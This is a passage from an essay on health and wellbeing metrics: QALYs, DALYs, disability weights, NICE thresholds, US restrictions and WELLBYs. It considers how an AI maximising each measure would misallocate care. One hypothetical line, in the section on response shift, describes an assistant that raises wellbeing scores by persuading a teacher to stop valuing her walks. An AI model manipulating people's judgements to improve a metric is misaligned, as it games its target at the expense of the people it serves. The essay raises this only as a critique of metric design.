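where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If respondents split evenly, the two states are equally healthy. If 69% choose A, it is half a unit healthier than B, and if 84% choose A, it is a full unit healthier. With 379,492 such answers, the researchers could place 220 states along one line.

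That line does not include death, so it cannot show how many years of deafness are as bad as a lost year of life. To set the scale, Salomon and colleagues asked some of the online respondents to compare programmes that save lives with programmes that prevent illness. If someone thinks preventing 5,000 cases of a lifelong illness does as much for health as preventing 1,000 deaths, their answer implies a weight of 1,000/5,000 = 0.2 for the illness. The team used answers about 30 health states to convert every position on the line into a weight.

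People in very different places largely agreed about who was healthier. Each survey's results had a correlation of at least 0.9 with the pooled results, except in Bangladesh, where it was 0.75. But the household surveys left out the questions about saving lives, and 93% of the online respondents had been through higher education. The weighting of illness against death, which matters most for minimising DALYs, therefore comes from an educated and self-selected group.

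### Disability and the value of being saved

Suppose two people will die without treatment and would each live ten more years with it. One would spend those years in full health. The other has a disability that the treatment doesn't affect, so each year counts as 0.7 QALYs. Saving the first produces 10 QALYs and saving the second produces 7. An AI that maximised QALYs would save the first if it could treat only one, and it would save seven people in full health (70 QALYs) over nine with the disability (63). Comparing treatments by DALYs gives the same result, because saving the disabled person prevents ten lost years but adds ten years with a disability weight of 0.3, for a net 7 DALYs averted.

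The philosopher John Harris made this objection in *QALYfying the Value of Life* (1987) and called the problem double jeopardy. Someone has the bad luck to be disabled, and then gets lower priority for life-saving treatment because of it. Harris holds that everyone who wants to go on living has an equal claim to be saved, however long or healthy the rest of their life would be.

Peter Singer and three colleagues replied in 1995 by asking what self-interested people would choose if they didn't know which patient they would be. Tossing a coin gives each of them a 50% chance of survival. A rule that always saves the patient in full health gives them the same chance, because each is equally likely to be either patient. But nobody survives with a disability under the rule, so it gives them 5 QALYs on average, compared with 4.25 for the coin toss. They would therefore choose the rule.

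The arithmetic is right, but it doesn't determine what is owed to the person who loses. A woman who has been disabled since birth never had a chance of winning that gamble, and she may reasonably say that her life is worth as much to her as anyone's is to them. Most people who defend QALYs in practice would rather not use them to choose between two patients in a ward.

It is less clear how often QALYs disadvantage disabled people when health services choose between treatments. In 2019 the National Council on Disability, which advises the American government, found enough evidence of discrimination to warrant concern. *Do Quality-Adjusted-Life-Year-Based Cost-Effectiveness Analyses Discriminate Against Disabled Patients?* (Ma, Neumann and colleagues, 2026) compared disabled and nondisabled patients in five theoretical scenarios and 11 published analyses. In nine of the 11 published analyses,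 the disabled group gained more QALYs or the treatment was better value for them. That can happen because someone in poor health has more room to improve. The finding matters for overall budgets, but it doesn't resolve Harris's objection, which concerns a treatment that saves a life and leaves the disability as it was.

### Weights from people who don't have the condition

Most QALY calculations use weights from the general population, according to a review cited in *Disability and Health State Utility Values*. The article compares this to interviewing a majority about a minority's experiences, and finds no evidence that nondisabled people can accurately report what disabled people's lives are like. Including some disabled people in the sample doesn't help much, because nondisabled people still outnumber them.

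Salomon and colleagues give the main arguments for asking the public anyway. In a democracy, the people who pay for health care and may need it have a claim to decide what it should prioritise. Patients know their own condition best, but they usually know little about the other conditions they would have to compare it with. Patients who have adapted to a condition may also rate it as so mild that preventing it seems hardly worthwhile.

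This last argument reveals a problem that remains no matter who is surveyed. Suppose the public gives paraplegia a weight of 0.6 and people with paraplegia give it 0.8. Using the public's weight, keeping a paraplegic person alive for ten years is worth 6 QALYs, and curing the paraplegia for ten years is worth 4. Using the patients' weight, the figures are 8 and 2. If everyone agreed on a weight of 1, paraplegic people's lives would count fully, but research into a cure would count for nothing. A disabled person can consistently want both equal treatment in an emergency and better treatment for the disability, but a single weight can't reflect both wishes.

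### Oregon's list

In 1989 Oregon decided to offer public health insurance to more poor people by covering fewer treatments. A commission would rank treatments, and the state would pay for them from the top down until the money ran out. The first list, in May 1990, ranked about 1,600 pairs of a condition and a treatment, mostly by cost per unit of health gained, using a unit much like the QALY.

The order astonished people. David Hadorn, a doctor and policy researcher, showed in *Setting Health Care Priorities in Oregon* (1991) that capping teeth came just above surgery for ectopic pregnancy, which can kill within hours. The commission's figures explain why:

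| | Gain in weight | Years | QALYs | Cost | Cost per QALY |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tooth capping | 0.08 | 4 | 0.32 | $38 | $119 |
| Surgery for ectopic pregnancy | 0.71 | 48 | 34 | $4,015 | $118 |

The operation does a hundred times as much good but also costs a hundred times as much, so the two have nearly the same cost per unit of benefit, and rounding alone can determine which ranks first.

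The commission withdrew the list. Its next version sorted treatments into broad categories, put those that save people from sudden fatal illness at the top, and let the commissioners move items by hand. In 1992 the federal government rejected the plan because it judged that the quality weights, which came from a survey of Oregonians, undervalued life with a disability. It approved the plan in 1993, after Oregon dropped those weights.

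Many of the commission's estimates of cost and duration were crude, and defenders of cost-effectiveness blamed them for the problem. But better data would not have removed it, because any treatment that is cheap enough will rank above a life-saving one, however little it does for each patient. Defenders could also say that two treatments with the same cost per QALY are equally good value for money but not necessarily equally important, and that a state able to afford both should pay for both.

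### Many small benefits against one life

The disability weights imply trades of the same kind. Mild hearing loss has a weight of 0.005. Curing 200 people of it for 40 years prevents 200 × 40 × 0.005 = 40 DALYs, the same number as saving the life of one person who would live another 40 years in full health. Of the 220 health states, 58 have weights below 0.05, so it takes more than 20 years in any of them to equal one lost year of life.

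Philosophers such as Frances Kamm and T. M. Scanlon think it is wrong to add up benefits in this way. None of the 200 people could claim to need help more than the dying person, and on this view it doesn't matter how many of them there are. The usual reply is that everyone accepts small risks of death for small benefits, for instance by driving to a restaurant. If each of the 200 would accept a 1 in 200 risk of losing 40 years of life in return for perfect hearing, the trade matches what each of them would choose alone.

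Many people with mild hearing loss would surely refuse this risk, though, because 1 in 200 is far greater than the risk of driving to a restaurant. If so, the weight of 0.005 is too high, and the problem lies partly in the weight and not only in the adding. Even if the weight were perfect, the two cases would differ, because the driver risks her own life for her own dinner, whereas the health service lets one person die to benefit others.

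NICE partly remedies this by multiplying the QALYs from a treatment by 1.2 if patients with the condition stand to lose between 12 and 18 QALYs compared with other people of their age, and by 1.7 if they stand to lose 18 or more. Patients can also qualify by losing a large enough share of their remaining QALYs. With these multipliers, it takes more small benefits to outweigh saving a life, but a large enough number still does.

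### Goods outside health

The EQ-5D has no question about loneliness, dignity or money, and it covers only the patient. If a drug for dementia lets a man's daughter go back to work, her career and her relief don't appear in his answers. Analysts can add the effects on carers, but only 25 (4%) of the technology appraisals that NICE published up to 2022 included carers' quality of life.

*Health and happiness research topics*, a series of essays on these measures, sets out a defence of measuring health alone that draws on Hausman. The argument is that a health service exists to improve health, while other departments can deal with loneliness and poverty, and that people agree more about what good health is than about what makes a life go well. But an AI with a general brief to make people better off cannot leave other problems to other departments, and if it counted only QALYs, it would have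 no reason to prefer a treatment that keeps a family together.

Some researchers have tried to broaden the questionnaire instead. The Extending the QALY project considered seven areas of life, including relationships, self-worth, control and physical sensations. Such a score would come closer to measuring welfare, but it would require the public to agree on how much self-worth is equivalent to a year of life, and a time trade-off is an awkward way to measure this. How well the existing scores match patients' own reports of wellbeing, particularly in mental illness, is a separate question.

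### Loss of health or loss of welfare

The Global Burden of Disease project has an answer to many of these criticisms. Its early weights did not clearly separate health from wellbeing, but Salomon and colleagues say that the newer ones measure loss of health rather than loss of welfare. They point out that losing a leg may damage someone's life much more in a country without disability insurance than in a country with it, although the loss of health is the same. On this account, a disability weight of 0.2 for blindness means that blind people are less healthy, not that their lives are worse or worth less.

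Some weights fell sharply after the change. Blindness went from 0.60 to 0.20, and Salomon and colleagues think the narrower question may be part of the reason. Infertility went from 0.18 to about 0.01. Such a low weight makes sense if the question is how well a body is working overall, but a couple who have tried for years to have a child would not see it as a measure of their loss.

It is doubtful whether the respondents separated health from welfare. Heroin and other opioid dependence received a weight of 0.641, higher than terminal cancer, and the researchers suspect that moral disapproval of drug use pushed it up. Salomon, Haagsma and colleagues (2015), in *Disability weights for the Global Burden of Disease 2013 study*, found that the weights are also sensitive to details in the descriptions. After they revised the description of complete hearing loss, its weight rose from 0.033 to 0.215,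 which made the measured benefit of preventing it more than six times as large.

Hausman objects that no fact settles whether a deaf person or a paraplegic person has more health. The strong agreement between countries doesn't refute this objection. People might agree because they perceive the same quantity, or because they share a view about which condition they would hate more.

More importantly, the reply works only if the weights are used just to describe health. Salomon and colleagues also recommend them for deciding which interventions are cost-effective, where preventing a smaller loss of health gets lower priority for funding. According to their weights, a year of terminal illness is a loss of 0.519 healthy years without medication and 0.508 with it, so medication prevents a loss of only 0.011 healthy years. An AI that minimised DALYs would conclude that relieving a dying person's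 symptoms for a year does about as much good as treating two people's mild hearing loss. If the project is right about what its weights measure, an AI meant to improve welfare should not minimise DALYs.

### Counting added years equally

Health economists have designed measures that value longer life separately from better health. One, called equal value of life years gained, counts every added year as a full year, whatever the patient's condition, but counts improvements in quality of life only during the years the patient would have lived anyway. Another, called health years in total, which Anirban Basu and colleagues proposed in 2020, also counts every added year as a full year, but it counts improvements in quality of life during the added years as well.

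Suppose a patient would live five years at 0.5 without treatment.

| Treatment | QALYs gained | Equal value of life years gained | Health years in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds five years, quality stays at 0.5 | 2.5 | 5 | 5 |
| Adds five years, quality rises to 0.8 throughout | 5.5 | 6.5 | 8 |
| Adds no years, quality rises to 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Someone in full health who gained five healthy years would score 5 on all three measures. Both alternatives give the disabled patient in the first row the same score, which solves Harris's problem, whereas the QALY gives that patient only half as much. The second row shows a drawback of the equal-value measure that PIPC, an American patient advocacy coalition, also points out. The measure doesn't count improvements in the quality of the added years, so a drug company would gain nothing by reducing side effects during those years.

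Both alternatives have trouble with states that patients consider worse than death. If a ventilator keeps someone alive for a year at a weight of −0.2, that year counts as a loss of 0.2 QALYs but as a gain of 1 on either alternative. An AI that maximised either alternative would have a reason to prolong dying against the patient's wishes. A designer should prevent this by letting patients refuse treatment, but the safeguard would then be the patient's decision rather than the measure.

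### NICE's rules in 2026

NICE divides the extra cost of a new medicine by the extra QALYs it produces and compares the result with a threshold. The threshold was £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY for many years, and *NICE Committee Decisions and Reasoning Around Acceptable ICERs* reports that it rose to £25,000 to £35,000 on 1 April 2026. If a treatment costs £300,000 and gives patients ten years in full health, it costs £30,000 per QALY, which is within the range. If it gives other patients ten years in health rated 0.7, it costs nearly £43,000 per QALY, which is above the range.

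The threshold should reflect what the health service gives up when it pays for a new drug. In 2015 Karl Claxton and colleagues estimated that the English health service produced a QALY for about every £13,000 it spent on existing care. If that is still roughly right, a medicine that costs £30,000 per QALY displaces more than two QALYs for each one it provides. A board paper from NICE (2025) instead links the recent rise in the threshold to a trade deal with the United States and to the government's industrial strategy. NICE already recommends 91% of the roughly 70 medicines it evaluates each year and expects the higher threshold to add three to five.

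NICE is also changing the weights. On 27 August 2026 it confirmed that it would replace the three-level values, which rest on interviews from the early 1990s, with new British values for the five-level questionnaire (Lamb, 2026, *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*). Lamb writes for the ABPI, the drug industry's trade association.

The new values tend to treat ill health as less bad. They therefore give more value to extending the life of someone who is ill and less to relieving the illness, just as the patients' weight did for paraplegia. Researchers commissioned by NICE recalculated a sample of its past decisions using the new values. The typical cost per QALY fell by 12% for cancer medicines, but rose by 59% for medicines that improve quality of life in other diseases without extending life, such as treatments for migraine and psoriasis. With a 59% rise, a medicine that used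 to cost £25,000 per QALY would now cost almost £40,000 per QALY.

That last estimate comes from only 11 results, and NICE expects little effect on access because small price cuts could offset the change. NICE acknowledges that people with some disabling conditions, including multiple sclerosis and Duchenne muscular dystrophy, could lose out. The ABPI examined 71 appraisals and thinks patients could lose access to some medicines. OHE, a health economics research organisation, notes that the new values favour cancer drugs for people near the end of life, a group that NICE's severity rules had given relatively less priority. An AI that used NICE's score as its target would have changed its priorities on 27 August, although the new values did not change any patient's health.

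### Legal limits in the United States

American law restricts QALYs mainly because of the objection about disability. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 bars Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older and some disabled people, from using cost per QALY as a threshold for coverage or payment. According to AAFA (2023), a charity for people with asthma and allergies, the ban also covers other measures that treat someone's life as worth less because they are disabled. A later law lets Medicare negotiate drug prices but forbids it to use research in ways that value extending the life of an elderly, disabled or terminally ill person less than extending anyone else's. AAKP, a kidney patients' association, cites this as evidence that federal law treats QALYs as discriminatory.

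A broader rule followed in May 2024, in the Federal Register's *Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability in Programs or Activities* (2024), for organisations that receive money from the federal health department, including most hospitals. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Value assessment methods* (2024), they may not deny disabled people an equal opportunity to receive care by using a tool that values extending a life less because the patient is disabled. This wording covers Harris's case almost exactly, and it would apply equally to a hospital's AI and a human committee. It does not prohibit using quality weights to compare two treatments for pain.

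The rule has so far remained in place. In August 2026 the government and three states asked a court to strike out other parts of the same regulations, which concern disabled people's right to live in the community. According to the National Health Law Program's *Statement of National Disability Organizations on the Department of Justice's Proposed Resolution* (2026), the proposal would not change the remaining provisions.

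In February 2024 the House of Representatives voted 211 to 208 for a bill that would go further and ban QALYs from all federal health programmes. Axios' *House approves ban on disputed measure for valuing treatments* (2024) reports that the Biden administration opposed the measure, partly because Medicare already had such a ban, and that one leading Democrat feared drug companies would use the bill to challenge efforts to lower prices. A new version, the *Protecting Health Care for All Patients Act of 2025*, had made no progress by June 2026, a year after its introduction.

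The federal health department still uses QALYs to assess the costs and benefits of its own regulations. *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley, 2026) lists a monetary value per QALY, along with a central estimate of $14.1 million for preventing one death. An official can therefore use QALYs to decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost, but not as a threshold for whether Medicare should pay for a patient's treatment.

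## How health relates to people's reports of their own lives

QALY and DALY weights mostly record how bad people think an illness would be. Researchers can instead ask people who have the illness how their lives are going, and compare their answers with those of healthy people. If reported wellbeing followed health closely, an AI could raise it by improving people's health.

To measure momentary feelings, researchers may ask people about their current mood at random times of day. The Day Reconstruction Method is a cheaper substitute. People divide the previous day into episodes, such as breakfast or the commute, and say how they felt during each. To measure life satisfaction, researchers may use the Cantril ladder, on which step 0 is the worst possible life for the respondent and step 10 is the best. *Health and happiness* used the Day Reconstruction Method and the ladder with 10,800 adults.

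People judge their lives as a whole by standards that illness can change. *Well-Being After Severe Brain Injury* points out that relatives who decide for a patient may rely on values the patient held before the injury but no longer holds. They may also overlook pleasant experiences in a life that the patient would rate as poor overall.

### How closely the reports follow health

*How strongly related are health status and subjective well-being?* (Ngamaba, Armitage and Panagioti, 2017), a meta-analysis of 29 studies, found an average correlation of 0.347 between health and subjective wellbeing. Differences in health therefore account for about 12% of the variation in wellbeing (0.347 squared). The correlation was somewhat higher for life satisfaction (0.365) than for happiness (0.307).

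The correlation was similar whether studies used what Ngamaba and colleagues classed as objective health (0.327) or people's own ratings of their health (0.355). But most of the 29 studies measured health with a questionnaire, so they provide little evidence about bodily readings. Questionnaires can also inflate the correlation, because someone in a bad mood may rate both their health and their life poorly. Even so, self-rated health explained only about 9% of the variation in life satisfaction across 32 European countries, and no more than 15% in any one country, according to *Well-Being in All Policies*.

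*Life Satisfaction and Blood Pressure* (Park, Kubzansky and Mendes, 2025) found no consistent association between the two. The study covered 16 groups of people in 10 countries, more than 110,000 in total, and trained staff had measured their blood pressure. More satisfied people had higher systolic pressure in ten of the groups and lower in the other six, and most of these differences were small enough to be due to chance.

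However, more satisfied people were less likely to say they had hypertension. Among people with high readings, those who were more satisfied with their lives were slightly less likely to report a diagnosis. Contented people may see doctors less often, or a diagnosis may make people less content. Park and colleagues took the readings on a single day, which is not enough to diagnose hypertension, but that kind of random error should not make life satisfaction more strongly linked to reported hypertension than to the readings. An assistant could therefore infer almost nothing about the retired teacher's blood pressure from her life satisfaction, or the reverse.

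### Which causes which

A correlation between health and happiness could also arise because happiness improves health. In *Does happiness itself directly affect mortality?* (2016), Liu, Floud and colleagues used the Million Women Study to test whether happiness lengthens life. They asked some 720,000 British women, with a median age of 59, how often they felt happy, and followed them for about ten years, during which 4% died. Unhappy women were more likely to die, but they had started in worse health. After the researchers adjusted for health, smoking, income and other differences, the death rate of unhappy women was 0.98 times that of women who were happy most of the time, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.94 to 1.01.

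Critics object that adjusting for health may have removed part of the effect, because years of unhappiness could have damaged a woman's health before the study began. The result is still good evidence that unhappiness has little direct effect on the risk of death over the following decade in women of this age.

The best evidence on cause and effect comes from experiments, but few have measured both health and wellbeing. In 2008 Oregon used a lottery to decide which low-income adults could apply for Medicaid, a public health insurance programme. *Health and Wellbeing* (Czap and Briguglio, 2025) reports that wellbeing rose in the first year, but that a study two years after the lottery no longer found the gain. That study (Baicker and colleagues, 2013) also found no significant improvement in blood pressure, cholesterol or HbA1c, although insurance reduced the share of people who screened positive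 for depression by about 9 percentage points. An AI system that judged the programme by its effect on biomarkers would have classed it as a failure.

### Mood on dialysis

Serious illness often lowers people's reported wellbeing less than healthy people expect. One explanation is adaptation, in which reported wellbeing moves back towards its earlier level after a lasting change. Another is that patients exaggerate how well they are doing, perhaps to avoid seeming to complain to the people who care for them.

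To find out which is right, Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005), in *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis*, studied 49 people with kidney failure and 49 healthy people of similar age, sex, race and education. Three times a week, the patients spent about three hours connected to a machine that filtered their blood. For seven days, everyone carried a handheld computer that beeped at random, usually once in each 90-minute period, and asked them to rate their mood from −2 (very unpleasant) to 2 (very pleasant).

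| | Patients | Healthy people |
|---|---|---|
| Average mood during the week | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Mood during the week, as recalled afterwards | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Mood when imagining life on dialysis | 0.63 | −0.38 |
| Mood when imagining never having had kidney disease | 1.16 | not asked |

The healthy participants expected dialysis to make their lives unpleasant on balance, but the patients' average mood was pleasant. The patients did not exaggerate how good they had felt, since their memories of the week matched what they had reported during it. However, they mistakenly thought they would be much happier if they had never been ill. They put their average mood in that case at 1.16, while the healthy participants' average was only 0.83.

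The difference in mood between the groups was small enough to be due to chance, but the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. It had an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.23 points, which is nearly half a standard deviation in these data. Riis and colleagues acknowledge that patients may have lowered their standards, so "very pleasant" may have meant something less pleasant to them than to healthy people. The researchers doubt this, partly because the gap between patients' ratings and healthy people's predictions persists on scales with more precise definitions.

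### Happiness in locked-in syndrome

Locked-in syndrome, which usually follows a brainstem stroke, leaves people conscious but almost completely paralysed. Many can communicate only by moving their eyes. Bruno and colleagues (2011) asked members of a French patients' association to rate their wellbeing on a scale from the worst period of their lives to the best period before their illness. Of the 65 patients in the analysis, 72% were happy, according to *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation*, although only 21% spent most of the day on activities they considered important.

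However, 58% said they would not want to be resuscitated if their heart stopped, and 7% wished for euthanasia. If the same people answered the questions about happiness and resuscitation, at least 30% were happy but did not want resuscitation. These answers can be consistent, because someone can enjoy life now and still fear the condition a cardiac arrest would leave them in. An AI therefore could not work out a patient's wishes about treatment from a happiness score.

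The figure of 72% may be too high. Only 91 of the 168 people invited replied, and the unhappiest may have been the least likely to do so. Relatives were often present, which could have discouraged patients from admitting that they were miserable. *Quality of life in patients with locked-in syndrome* (Rousseau, Baumstarck and colleagues, 2015) followed 39 patients for six years, and nearly three-quarters reported a stable or better quality of life at the end. The severity of their physical disability at the start did not predict their later quality of life. But the follow-up could include only survivors, and those who had become most unhappy may have been less likely to take part again.

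### Following people into disability

Studies that compare patients with other people cannot show how happy the patients were before they became ill. Panel studies avoid this problem because researchers interview the same people every year, including some who become disabled during the study.

In *Long-Term Disability Is Associated With Lasting Changes in Subjective Well-Being* (2007), Richard Lucas used two such panels to study people who became disabled. He followed 679 people in Germany for an average of about seven years before and seven years after the disability began, and 272 people in Britain for a shorter time. Their wellbeing fell by 0.40 to 1.27 standard deviations, depending on the country and the severity of the disability, and recovered little.

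Oswald and Powdthavee (2008) found more recovery in British data, estimating that people regained 30% to 50% of the loss, depending on how disabled they were (as reported by Czap and Briguglio). If someone's life satisfaction fell from 7.5 to 6.0 after an accident, 40% adaptation would bring it back to 6.6, still 0.9 points below where it started, perhaps for decades. Stöckel and colleagues (2023) also found that large initial losses shrink over time, more for life satisfaction than for self-rated health, but that the amount of recovery varies widely.

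These results conflict less with the dialysis study than they seem to. The smallest lasting loss that Lucas found, 0.4 standard deviations, is about the size that a comparison of 49 pairs could miss. The conditions also differ, since someone whose kidneys have failed can settle into a routine on dialysis, whereas many disabilities get worse or involve pain. Czap and Briguglio cite evidence that people with chronic pain adapt slowly or not at all. The panel studies are the better guide to disability in general because they measure each person's own loss. They show that people typically adapt only in part, so a designer should not assume that people will get used to a disability and that an AI can therefore ignore it.

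### Happy patients who would pay to be cured

A condition may still matter to people who have completely adapted to it. In a colostomy, a surgeon connects the bowel to an opening in the abdomen, and waste collects in a bag. Some patients later have the operation reversed. *Misremembering Colostomies?* (Smith, Sherriff and colleagues, 2006) found that current patients were about as happy as former patients whose bowels worked normally again. But when asked how much of their remaining life they would give up to live without the colostomy, current patients answered about 15% on average, or three years for someone with 20 years left.

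Former patients, who had lived with a colostomy themselves, would have given up considerably more, about as much as members of the public who had never had one.

If happiness is all that matters, both groups are making a mistake, and the dialysis patients' belief that they would have been much happier without kidney disease shows that such mistakes are common. But current patients may also care about things a happiness rating leaves out, such as privacy, sex or being able to swim without embarrassment. On a desire-fulfilment theory, the colostomy then makes their lives worse even when their mood is as good as anyone's. An AI that looked only at their happiness would have no reason to offer them a reversal. The study doesn't show how much of the 15% is error, but it would be odd to assume that all of it is, since current patients know what the condition is like.

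### Physical and mental illness

When researchers derive weights from reported wellbeing instead of public preferences, mental illness usually gets more weight and physical illness less. In the older British values for the EQ-5D, which are based on public preferences, moderate anxiety or depression gets about the same deduction (0.071) as some problems with walking (0.069). Dolan and Metcalfe (2012), in *Valuing Health*, compared such preferences with people's reports of their own wellbeing and found that anxiety and depression were associated with a much larger loss of life satisfaction than problems with walking were.

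People in poor physical health may also be happier than their QALY weight suggests. Bernfort and colleagues (2018) surveyed people in Sweden whose health counted as worse than death on the British weights, and many reported being reasonably happy. An AI that maximised QALYs would count each further year of their lives as a loss.

One reason for the difference is that physical limitations take up less of people's attention than anxiety or depression. Someone who imagines being unable to walk far thinks about walking, but a person with bad knees spends most of the day thinking about other things. Anxiety and depression are harder to put aside because they affect how a person experiences everything else. The survey questions may also explain part of the difference. A depressed person's low rating of their life can be a symptom of depression as well as a judgement about its effects, so measures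 of depression and life satisfaction overlap in a way that measures of walking and life satisfaction do not.

The DALY has a similar difficulty with mental illness, because its surveys ask which of two people is healthier, and respondents may not think of a sad person as unhealthy. Pinsent (2024), in *Does a DALY approach underrate the badness of mental illness?*, estimated how large the error is for CEARCH, an organisation that researches which causes donors should support. The official weight for a year of depression works out at about 0.27. Pinsent first multiplied it by 1.20, because a study by Pyne and colleagues (2009) had found that depressed people rate depression as about 20% worse than the public does. With most other illnesses, patients' ratings are the same as the public's or milder. Pinsent then added 0.066 for the higher risk of suicide:

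0.27 × 1.20 + 0.066 ≈ 0.39,

which is 44% above the official weight.

Both steps are questionable. Depression makes people judge many things more harshly, so depressed people's ratings may not be more accurate than the public's. The suicide figure relies on an estimate that depression raises the risk about 40 times in men and 25 times in women, and Pinsent warns that these numbers depend heavily on how common depression is. The global disease estimates also count suicides separately as years of life lost, so using the 0.39 weight to add up the total burden of disease would count those deaths twice. The weight makes more sense for judging a treatment, which prevents some of the deaths along with the illness. An AI that targeted DALYs would probably do too little about depression, though how much too little is uncertain.

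### The WELLBY

Some economists propose replacing the QALY with a unit that counts reported wellbeing directly. A WELLBY, or wellbeing-adjusted life year, is a change of one point on a 0 to 10 life-satisfaction scale for one person for one year. If a programme changes person *i*'s life satisfaction in year *t* from *LS*⁰ to *LS*¹, its total effect is

WELLBYs = Σ*ᵢ* Σ*ₜ* (*LS*¹*ᵢₜ* − *LS*⁰*ᵢₜ*).

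The WELLBY covers loneliness, grief and debt as well as illness, and it can include carers, whom most QALY calculations leave out. A programme that raises the life satisfaction of 1,000 people by 0.2 points for two years produces 400 WELLBYs.

The British government uses WELLBYs to assess public spending. In 2021 the Treasury added guidance on wellbeing to the Green Book, its manual for judging whether projects are worth their cost. The Treasury values a WELLBY at £13,000 in 2019 prices, with a range from £10,000 to £16,000, so the programme above would be worth £5.2 million.

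The lower figure comes from the QALY. The Treasury valued a QALY at £70,000 and assumed that the step from a state as bad as death to full health is worth 7 points of life satisfaction. Using survey data, Huang, Frijters and colleagues (2018) estimated that a move from 0 to 1 on the QALY scale goes with a rise of only about 2.3 points. At £13,000 a point, a QALY would then be worth about £30,000, less than half of the Treasury's figure. The 7-point and 2.3-point estimates are not strictly comparable, because surveys cannot measure life satisfaction at death. But the choice between them could determine whether an AI that maximised WELLBYs put its effort into hospitals or into something else.

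Saving lives raises a further problem, because the formula then needs a value for a whole year of life, not only for a change within it. If 0 on the scale is as bad as being dead, a year at 8 counts twice as much as a year at 4. Pinsent points out that this makes lives in rich countries up to twice as valuable as lives in poor ones. If the neutral point is 5 instead, the average Kenyan, at 4.4, has a life of negative value, and an AI that maximised WELLBYs would count saving that person as a loss. John Harris made a similar objection to QALYs, though in his case the people who lose out are the disabled rather than the unhappy.

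### Whether people use the scale alike

Adding up life-satisfaction scores assumes that a point means roughly the same thing for everyone. The Unjournal's *Linear WELLBYs for Comparing Interventions* (2026), a briefing for a workshop in March 2026, separates two ways in which this can fail. Suppose a person's true wellbeing *u* depends on their answer as

*u* = *a* + *b* × *LS*.

People with different values of *a* give different answers even when they are equally well off. This doesn't matter for measuring changes, because subtracting the earlier score from the later one cancels out *a*. Differences in *b* are more serious. If *b* is 0.5 for one person and 1.5 for another, a reported gain of 2 points is worth 1 unit to the first person and 3 to the second.

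A randomised trial helps because chance spreads people with high and low *b* evenly between the treatment and control groups. The trial can then show whether a treatment works, but comparing the size of its effect with that of a treatment in another country still requires *b* to be similar in both places. Daniel Benjamin and colleagues have proposed asking everyone extra questions that they should all answer the same way, and using the differences in their answers to correct for how each person uses the scale.

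Randomisation does not help if the treatment itself changes how people answer, which researchers call response shift. A course of therapy might make someone's life better, teach them to judge the same life more kindly, or do both, and the score alone can't show which happened. An AI that aimed for high ratings could exploit this by changing how people judge their lives, like the assistant that persuaded the teacher to stop valuing her walks.

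Many studies also measure symptoms instead of life satisfaction, so analysts have to convert one into the other, which can go wrong. In Pinsent's example, someone's score on a 27-point depression questionnaire falls from 24 to 12. That is an improvement of about three standard deviations, but the person is probably still among the most depressed 5% of the population. An improvement of three standard deviations in life satisfaction would be about 6.5 points, enough to take someone from the bottom of the scale to the average for Italy.

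### Whether the steps are equal

WELLBYs also require that a step from 3 to 4 be worth as much as a step from 7 to 8. In *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* (2019), the economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang argue that survey answers cannot establish this. The answers show only that someone who moves from 3 to 4 feels better, so any spacing that keeps the steps in order fits the data equally well.

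The spacing between points on a wellbeing scale can reverse a conclusion about which treatment helps more. Suppose one treatment raises a person's score from 8 to 9 and another raises a different person's score from 2 to 4. The second seems twice as good. But if true wellbeing is the square of the score, the first treatment adds 17 units (81 − 64) and the second adds 12 (16 − 4). If wellbeing is the square root of the score, the second treatment adds more than three times as much as the first.

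Caspar Kaiser and Anthony Lepinteur reply that Bond and Lang are right about the mathematics, but that reversing most findings would take an implausible spacing, as The Unjournal explains. *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings* (Kaiser and Andrew Oswald, 2022) provides some evidence about the true spacing. Kaiser and Oswald used surveys that followed tens of thousands of people in three countries to compare their satisfaction scores with what they did next. People with lower scores were more likely to leave a job, a partner or a neighbourhood, and the likelihood rose in a roughly straight line as scores fell.

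That is reassuring for the middle of the scale, where most people are, but only if the urge to leave grows in proportion to unhappiness. It is weaker evidence about the bottom of the scale, where few people answer and where Pinsent suspects that the gap between 1 and 3 is much larger than the gap between 6 and 8. If that is right, an AI that maximised WELLBYs would give too little help to the most miserable people. The scale also stops at 0, so it can't record further suffering in someone who already answers 0.

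### Losses that people stop reporting

The economist Amartya Sen raises a different objection, which would apply even if everyone used the scale in the same way and its steps were equal. People who have been deprived for a long time may learn to expect little, and then report that they are content. Sen's example is a survey conducted near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. In it, 48.5% of widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5% of widows, although widows in India were a particularly deprived group. Sen (2002) also observed, in *Health: perception versus observation*, that people in Kerala reported more illness than people in Bihar, a much poorer Indian state, but lived far longer.

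Recent data show a similar pattern between countries. The Global Flourishing Study surveys about 200,000 people in 22 countries every year. In its first wave, from 2022 and 2023, Levin, Wortham and colleagues found that people's average ratings of their physical health, on a scale from 0 to 10, ranged from 5.97 in Japan to 8.29 in Indonesia. Yet people in Japan live more than ten years longer than people in Indonesia. Adaptation may explain this, but so may Japan's older population and the tendency of Japanese respondents to avoid the ends of a scale. An AI that directed medical help to the countries with the lowest ratings would start with Japan, even though it is one of the healthiest.

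Sen's argument is weaker against life satisfaction than against self-rated health. Average life satisfaction is much lower in poor countries, as the Kenyan figure shows, but if poor people fully adapted to poverty, they would be about as satisfied as rich people. Disabled people in the panel studies did not fully adapt either. Adaptation therefore usually hides only part of a loss.

How people adapt also matters. Some people find a good substitute for what they have lost, as in Schroeder's example of wheelchair basketball. A widow who stops mentioning her pain because nobody has ever treated it has no such substitute, but she could rate her life just as highly. In cases like hers, a bodily indicator can correct the report. A blood test for anaemia gives the same result whether or not she expects to feel well, and after taking iron tablets she might realise that the tiredness she had taken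 for granted came from an illness.

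## What people choose when health and other goods conflict

Health scores and happiness ratings leave out things people care about, and people's choices can reveal some of these. Some patients would refuse treatment that keeps them alive, and some students prefer careers they expect to make them less happy. An AI that treated all such choices as mistakes would override much of what people value, but one that never treated any choice as a mistake would help a smoker who wants to quit buy more cigarettes.

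### Survival that patients would refuse

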